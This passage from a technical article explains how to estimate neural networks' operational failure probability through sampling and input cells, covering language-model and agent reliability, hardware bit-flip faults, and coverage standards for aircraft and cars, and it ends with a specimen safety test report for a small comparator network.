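5. Repeat step 4 until the sample is large enough, then label it.

For example, suppose one neuron is in its lower section for 80% of the pool and in its upper section for 20%. A sample with the same split has a cross-entropy of 0.50, while a sample split evenly has 0.69. The estimated accuracy is the share of correct answers in the sample.

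The formula is also closely related to coverage. If every combination of sections were equally common in the pool, minimising the cross-entropy would spread the sample over as many combinations as possible, as a coverage target does. Li and colleagues' method instead gives common activity more weight than rare activity.

They compared it with random sampling in 20 experiments on digits, driving and photographs, mostly with samples of 35 to 180 inputs. Its estimates had 0.375 to 0.708 times the variance of those from random sampling. The variance of a random-sampling estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size, so a ratio of 0.5 means the method needs half as many labels to reach the same variance. The saving was smallest for a digit network that was already 98.7% accurate. Choosing 100 images took 8 seconds for that network and 7 minutes for VGG-19.

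Grouping inputs by the network's confidence worked even better on networks with good training data, with ratios of 0.20 to 0.38. When the researchers swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, the ratios rose to between 2.9 and 3.8, so random sampling was far better. The method relies on the network's confidence, and a badly trained network can be confident when it is wrong.

### Sampling more of the likely failures

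A representative sample wastes labels on an accurate network, as *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out, because most of the labels only confirm right answers. The tester can choose suspicious inputs more often and correct for this in the estimate:

Estimated failure probability = (1/n) · (sum of zi/(N·πi) over the sample)

N is the size of the pool, πi is the chance of choosing input i on each draw, and zi is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failing input counts as a fifth of a failure if its chance of selection was five times the average, and as two failures if its chance was half the average. If 100 labels reveal ten failures of the first kind and one of the second, the estimate is (10·0.2 + 2)/100 = 4%. Half of this comes from one input, so a single failure on an input that looked safe can raise the estimate sharply.

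Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on 11 networks. These are the average numbers of failures they found with 200 labels:

| Method | Digits | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Chance proportional to the network's uncertainty | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
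| DeepEST, using uncertainty | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Most of the methods estimated accuracy about equally well, so the third method found nearly five times as many failures on digits without a clear loss of precision. Li and colleagues' method was mostly no better than random sampling, and often worse on the 100-class photographs, so its savings may depend on the network and the pool. DeepEST chooses inputs step by step, concentrating on those related to suspicious inputs already in the sample. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST and reported accurate estimates, but Guerriero and colleagues found it to be one of the two least accurate methods.

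The tester can also label more inputs from the groups with the most varied results, as AcTracer does. Neyman allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Suppose 900 inputs have a failure probability of 1% and 100 have one of 50%. Out of 100 labels, 64 would go to the large group and 36 to the small one, and the variance of the estimate would be about a third of what random sampling gives. In practice, the tester has to guess which groups vary most. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies the idea to language models and compares methods with budgets of 100 labels.

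### Dividing the inputs into cells

A tester can also split the possible inputs into cells, estimate the failure probability λi in each one, and weight it by the probability Opi that an input falls there:

λ = Op1·λ1 + Op2·λ2 + ...

Here is the comparator network with four cells, where "low" means a reading below 0.5 and "high" means one above it:

| x1, x2 | Failure probability in the cell | Use in profile A | Use in profile B |
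|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 10/32 | 25% | 5% |
| High, high | 7/32 | 25% | 5% |
| High, low | 1/32 | 25% | 45% |
| Low, high | 0 | 25% | 45% |
| **Overall failure probability** | | **14.1%** | **4.1%** |

The tester can recalculate the total for a new profile without running more tests, as long as the mix of inputs within each cell stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells, so that all the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. They demonstrate the method on a network that, like the comparator, takes two numbers between 0 and 1:

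1. Measure how close together two data points with different labels can be. The distance was 0.004013, so they chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the operational profile by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding up the curves. Multiply the result at the centre of each cell by the cell's area.
3. Give each cell the label of the data points in it. If it has none, run random inputs from the cell and use the network's most common answer. If its data points have different labels, assume that the network always fails there.
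4. Run random inputs in each remaining cell and count the wrong answers.
5. Add up the weighted results and calculate an upper bound from their variance.

The estimated failure probability was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. An average that gave every cell equal weight was 0.298%, because this network's mistakes lie in an area that users visit often. (The bound follows only if the figure of 0.000004 in the variance column is really a standard deviation. If it were a variance, the bound would be about 0.88%.)

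The network's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. Step 3 may explain part of the difference, because it treats an empty cell where the network is always wrong the same as one where it is always right. On the comparator, the missed alarms fill a band about 31 cells wide, and the method would overlook almost the whole fault unless the tester had labelled data there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such regions break their assumption, and suggest that people label them.

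Images have too many cells to check them all, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each digit image to eight numbers and tested only the 170,000 most likely cells. At 0.43 seconds per cell, this takes about 20 hours. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% for digits, compared with a test error of 2.4%, and 23.4% for small colour photographs, compared with 8.5%. The estimates also include slightly altered images and assume that every small change to the pixels is equally likely in use.

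*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) tests a random sample of cells instead and extends the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that reads traffic signs. Training on adversarial examples usually lowered the estimated failure probability, but on the ground robot it reduced average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to 0.81. According to the paper, such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

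### Language models and agents

Nobody can list the cells of a language model's inputs, but the model's failure rate still depends on the mix of tasks. Zhao cites *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading questions. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, the model would answer 87.3% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it would answer 58.8% correctly. The evaluation used the sizes of public datasets as a stand-in for an operational profile because it had no data on real use.

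The failure rate also depends on how users word a task. Zhao reports that changing only the format of a prompt shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A tester therefore needs to know how often users choose each wording as well as how often they request each task.

Zhao recommends stating exactly whose use a claim covers. In one example, a company would accept a customer service model for billing disputes only with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong billing advice or the disclosure of private data. Reaching that confidence would take 119 independent conversations with no serious failures. Zhao presents this as a research agenda and says that nobody has yet validated the whole process.

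Usage data can also be scarce. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a range of operational profiles instead of a single one. In its model, if m of M recorded tasks are of one type, that type's share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets the degree of caution. With s = 2, two tasks out of eight give a range of 20% to 40%, and 200 out of 800 give 24.9% to 25.2%.

The same paper combines the failure probabilities of several agents according to how they work together. If a task needs three agents in a row and each fails independently 1% of the time, the system fails about 3% of the time. If the three take a majority vote instead, it fails about 0.03% of the time. But agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real figure for voting could be much closer to 1%.

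### Hardware faults

A network can also fail because a hardware error changes its weights or activations. Radiation, for example, can flip a bit in memory. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects the computation on every input until the program reloads the weight, while one in an activation usually affects the computation on a single input.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and 23 for the remaining digits. The table shows what happens when one bit flips in the comparator's bias of -0.25, with random readings between 0 and 1. Bits are numbered 0 to 31, and bit 31 is the sign.

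| Flipped bit | New bias | Failure probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -0.25 | 14.1% | Misses some alarms |
| 31 (sign) | 0.25 | 50% | The alarm always sounds |
| 30 (highest exponent bit) | -8.5 × 10^37 | 50% | The alarm never sounds |
| 29 (next exponent bit) | -1.4 × 10^-20 | About 0% | The flip repairs the network |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | -0.125 | 7.4% | Misses fewer alarms |
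| 22 (highest remaining bit) | -0.375 | 19.9% | Misses more alarms |
| 0 (lowest bit) | -0.25000003 | 14.1% | No noticeable change |

In experiments on real networks, the effect of a fault also depends on the position of the affected bit. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that faults in high exponent bits cause disproportionately large errors, and that flipping one of the most significant bits in the weights can make a network's answers almost random.

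The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number's original value. Flipping bit 29 changes -0.25 to almost zero, but it turns a weight of 2 into 3.7 × 10^19. *TreeFI* (2026) found that flipping the same bit in different activation values of one layer had very different effects, so it divides its tests by value range as well as by layer and bit position. Layers also differ, and *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites evidence that in image networks, layers closer to the input are more fragile than later ones.

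Testers measure these effects by fault injection, which means changing bits deliberately. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) selects each weight or activation with the same small probability and flips one bit in each selected number. It then measures the accuracy, repeats the process with new random locations, and averages the loss in accuracy. With a million weights and a selection probability of 0.00001, a trial damages ten weights on average.

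To get a failure rate per hour, a tester has to combine the result with data about the hardware:

Failures per hour = flips per bit per hour × number of bits × share of flips that cause a failure

Suppose a network has a million 32-bit weights, or 32 million bits. If each bit flips once in 10^12 hours on average and 2% of flips cause a failure, the network will fail about 6.4 × 10^-7 times per hour. Flipping about 3,000 randomly chosen bits, rather than all 32 million, would be enough to measure the 2% to within half a percentage point.

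This rate applies only to random faults. An attacker can pick the most damaging bits, and *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites an attack that reduced accuracy by up to 99%. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which locates damaged parts of language models, also flips bits chosen for their large effect, so its experiments are useful for testing repairs but don't measure how much harm an average flip does.

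One defence is to store three copies of a weight and use the value that at least two of them share. Since this triples the memory, *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) applies it only to critical weights. This method would protect the comparator's bias from bit flips, but it would not correct the bias's wrong value of -0.25.

### When an estimate stops being valid

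An estimate of the failure probability applies to one network under one operational profile. In Li and colleagues' experiments, covering parts of the picture reduced one driving network's accuracy score from 91.8 to 83.5, and lowering the resolution of photographs reduced VGG-19's accuracy from 72.7% to 63.3%. Accuracy can also fall on new data that hasn't been deliberately altered. Guerriero and colleagues cite a study in which networks' accuracy on previously unseen small photographs was 3% to 15% lower than their published accuracy.

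If the mix of inputs changes but no new kinds appear, the tester can still set an upper limit on the failure probability. For example, if no kind of input becomes more than three times as common as before, each term in the sum for λ at most triples, so a failure probability below 1% stays below 3%. No such limit exists for inputs that never occurred in the old profile, so a tester should monitor the inputs the network receives in use and look especially for unfamiliar ones.

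Wrong labels distort small failure probabilities most. Suppose a network with two possible answers fails on 0.1% of inputs and 1% of the labels are wrong. The network appears to fail on about 1.1%, and most of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes. If the tester knows the share of wrong labels, e, the corrected estimate is (observed share - e)/(1 - 2e). However, a small mistake in e can easily be larger than the failure probability.

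Overlooked failures make the estimated failure rate too low. If reviewers miss one failure in five, it takes 373 straight passes instead of 299 to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Zhao cites research in which people missed some of language models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

Retraining produces a different network, so the old passes no longer count as tests of it. The same is true of compression to 8-bit numbers and, for a language model, of changes to the system prompt, the filters or the documents it searches. The tester can avoid starting again by running the old and new versions on the same random inputs. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if their answers differ, so:

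New failure probability ≤ old failure probability + share of answers that differ

Comparing the old and new versions' answers requires no labels. If the old version's failure probability is below 1% and the two versions agree on 2,995 random inputs, the new version's failure probability is below 1.1%. The 1% limit on the old version's failures and the 0.1% limit on disagreement each have 95% confidence, so the combined limit has at least 90%. If retraining has changed many answers, the combined limit is too loose to be useful, and the tester has to label a new sample.

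## Reporting structural tests as safety evidence

A safety report has to persuade someone who did not run the tests, usually a regulator or an independent assessor. For ordinary aircraft software, the assessor can compare a coverage figure with a fixed requirement. The guidance on neural networks is newer and much less specific, so the tester has to explain what each figure means.

### International testing standards

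ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), better known as TR 29119-11, lists six coverage measures in its clause on white-box testing of neural networks. The table applies them to tests T1 to T4 of the comparator network. The definitions of the first five come from ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (2021), which uses the same names.

| Measure | What counts as covered | Result for T1 to T4 |
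|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron whose activation value exceeds 0 in some test | 100% |
| Threshold coverage | A neuron whose value exceeds a chosen threshold in some test | 50% at 0.75 |
| Sign change coverage | A neuron whose value is positive in one test and negative in another | 0% after the ReLU, 100% before it |
| Value change coverage | A neuron whose value differs between two tests by more than a chosen amount | 100% for 0.4, 50% for 0.6 |
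| Sign-sign coverage | A pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, if a sign change in the earlier one causes a sign change in the later one | 100%, counting inactive neurons as negative |
| Layer coverage | Activity compared across a whole layer, as in top-k coverage | 100% for top-k with k = 1 |

Sign change coverage makes sense for activation functions with outputs from -1 to 1, a range ISTQB describes as typical. A ReLU neuron never has a negative output, so the same four tests can score 100% if the tester measures values before ReLU is applied and 0% if the tester measures them after.

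The same name can refer to different measures. For sign-sign coverage, Sun and colleagues require all the other neurons in the earlier layer to keep their signs, while ISTQB's 2021 definition requires the other neurons in the later layer to keep theirs. Between T1 and T3, a1 and a2 both switch, b1 switches and b2 stays inactive. Read literally, ISTQB's definition counts both a1 → b1 and a2 → b1 as covered, although you can't tell from these two tests which neuron made b1 switch. The definition by Sun and colleagues counts neither. A report should therefore include the definition as well as the name.

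There is little agreement on how useful the six measures are. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, complains that TR 29119-11 gives each one a couple of sentences and doesn't explain its validity. It also objects to counting a neuron as active whenever its output is above 0. A sigmoid neuron's output is always above 0, so any single input would give a network of them 100% coverage. The institute concludes that auditors should not ask for TR 29119-11.

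ISTQB's 2021 syllabus reports little objective evidence that coverage measures for neural networks are effective. It says the evidence for statement and decision coverage is also thin, even though testers have used these measures for over 50 years and safety standards require them. It suggests that neuron coverage may be most useful as a warning when a test suite fails to reach 100%.

In the 2026 edition, ISTQB replaces the sign and value measures with neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage. It recommends these mainly for finding untested parts of a network, and warns that a network can have the right activations for the wrong reasons. Commercial tools for these measures are still scarce.

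TR 29119-11 remains in print. ISO/IEC closed a review of it on March 5, 2026, a step that comes before a decision to confirm, revise or withdraw a document. Meanwhile, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), or TS 42119-2, provides a newer overview of testing AI systems. Its starting point is risk:

1. Identify what could go wrong, such as biased training data or a model that performs badly.
2. Estimate how likely each problem is and how much harm it could do.
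3. Choose tests or reviews that reduce the most important risks, along with suitable coverage measures.
4. Document the work according to the general software testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3.

TS 42119-2 adds two levels of testing to the usual ones, one for the data and one for the trained model. It places structural techniques such as branch testing at the level of the underlying code, and has a separate clause for specialist coverage measures. Under this approach, a tester has to explain which risk a coverage figure helps to reduce. For the comparator, the main risk is a missed alarm, which full neuron coverage does almost nothing to reduce.

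A companion document, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which complement testing. Its final draft refers readers to TR 29119-11 for testing itself. The draft went back to the committee after a vote that ended in September 2025, so a report should not cite it as an agreed standard.

### Aircraft

DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, sets coverage requirements for aircraft software according to the harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could be catastrophic needs full MC/DC as well as statement and decision coverage. The next level down requires statement and decision coverage, and the level below that requires only statement coverage.

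Measuring structural coverage of aircraft software is meant to reveal gaps in the requirements and in the tests derived from them. Some code may also stay unexecuted because it belongs to an option that the aircraft doesn't use, in which case the engineers have to show that nobody can switch it on by accident.

This check still works for the program that runs a network, but not for the trained weights, because a single test can execute all the code. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) therefore say that MC/DC doesn't fit neural networks. They question what anyone could learn from perfect code coverage about a network's response to rare inputs, and point out that accidents often involve several conditions at once. One of their examples is a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

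EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, puts more emphasis on data and training. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Much of it is about learning assurance, the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. The developer must justify confidence that the system meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

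For the comparator network, this would involve the following checks:

- **Data.** The test data should represent all the readings the alarm will receive, including pairs that are close together. T1 to T4 include no case in which x1 is only slightly larger.
- **Generalisation.** The network should do about as well on new readings as on those used during development. It passes T1 to T4 but fails on about 14% of random readings.
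- **Robustness.** Small changes in the readings should not cause wrong answers. The network fails this check near (0.75, 0.6).

None of these checks requires neuron coverage, though it could help a tester look for gaps in the data. EASA states that its paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval, and EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles a question for one project. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses issue papers similarly.

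EASA's paper also mentions an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is preparing. A developer should agree early with the regulator on which edition applies and whether it calls for any coverage of the trained model, rather than assume that a DO-178C figure will be enough.

The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), based on work that ended in September 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. One strategy it assesses is run-time assurance, in which a simpler system monitors the network during flight and takes over if the network's output looks unsafe. A good monitor can limit the harm from faults that the tests missed. The monitor needs its own safety evidence, but ordinary software tests may be enough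 if its rules are simple.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicle electronics, also links code coverage to risk. It strongly recommends branch coverage and MC/DC at its highest safety level. According to ISO/IEC, it also recommends formal methods for some safety-critical systems. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their data and the argument that they are safe enough.

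### A specimen report

According to ISTQB's 2021 syllabus, the documentation of an AI component typically includes the version, intended use, decision thresholds, test data, test results and the independence of the testing. The specimen below adds the coverage settings and the limits of each result. All the figures except those for the reliability test come from calculations on the comparator network. For the reliability test, we assume that 400 random pairs of readings produced 56 failures, which is close to the expected number.

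| Item | Entry | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Comparator 1.0, 32-bit numbers, bias of b1 equal to -0.25 | The results apply to this exact network. | A corrected or converted copy would give the same results. |
| Requirement | Sound the alarm exactly when x1 exceeds x2, for readings from 0 to 1 | There is a clear right answer for every input. | The sensors supply accurate readings. |
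| Code coverage | 100% of statements and branches with T1 | The tests have run all the code. | The weights and biases are right. |
| Neuron coverage | T1 to T4, threshold 0, measured after the ReLU: 4 of 4 neurons, 100% | Every neuron can become active. | The neurons produce the right answer together. |
| Pattern coverage | T1 to T4, same threshold: 4 of 9 feasible patterns, 44% | The suite misses five kinds of activity that can occur. | Every input with a covered pattern gets the right answer. |
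| Uncovered patterns | 0101, 1000, 1100, 1101 and 1111 | More tests could fill these gaps, since all five patterns are feasible. | The missing patterns are rare or harmless. |
| Oracle | Direct comparison of x1 and x2; T1 to T4 all pass | The network is right on these four inputs. | It is right on other inputs. |
| Mutation result | 4 of 8 mutants killed, counting only changed alarm decisions | The suite detects some large errors, such as a reversed sign. | It would detect a wrong bias. |
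| Reliability estimate | 56 missed alarms and no false alarms in 400 independent tests; failure probability 14.0%, with a 95% interval of 10.6% to 17.4% | The network often fails if both readings are random between 0 and 1. | It fails equally often with a different mix of readings. |
| Proof | No false alarm for any readings in the permitted range | The alarm stays off whenever x1 does not exceed x2, assuming exact arithmetic. | The alarm sounds whenever it should. |

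The summary of this report should begin with the 56 missed alarms and recommend against using the network. A reader who saw only the first few coverage figures could easily conclude that the network is fit to use. Even the 14% failure probability is misleadingly low, because only about half the random pairs require an alarm, and the network misses about 28% of those.

The tester should also explain each gap in coverage. Four of the five missing patterns are missing because both tests with x1 larger than x2 set x2 to 0 and x1 to at least 0.45. The fifth, 0101, occurs when x1 is no larger than x2 and the readings add up to more than 0.5 but no more than 0.75, and no test covered that case. Testing the inputs (0.2, 0.4), (0.2, 0), (0.35, 0.2), (0.35, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.5) would fill all five gaps, and the network fails on three of these inputs.

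The other seven of the 16 conceivable patterns have been proved infeasible, so the report can leave them out of the total. It would be wrong to leave out a pattern just because a search failed to produce it.

The proof in the last row takes one step. If x1 does not exceed x2, a1 is 0 and the output is ReLU(a2 - 0.25) - a2, which is never positive. This is much stronger evidence than finding no false alarms in 400 tests, but it covers only one of the two ways the network could fail.

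For a large network, the tester would have to replace pattern coverage with a measure that is feasible to compute, and state which layers it covers. For k-multisection coverage, the report should also include the value of k and identify the data used to set each neuron's range. The tester can group millions of uncovered sections by layer and investigate a random sample, since explaining each one isn't feasible. The tester should keep the inputs, random seeds and analysis code so that an assessor can repeat the calculation.

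Suppose the developer now corrects the bias of b1 to 0. The report needs a new version number, and the tester has to repeat the mutation and reliability tests. The requirement now has a complete proof in exact arithmetic, so the reliability test mainly checks the code and the hardware. Neuron coverage is still 100%. Pattern coverage rises from 44% to 80% with the same four tests, because four of the nine previously feasible patterns can no longer occur.
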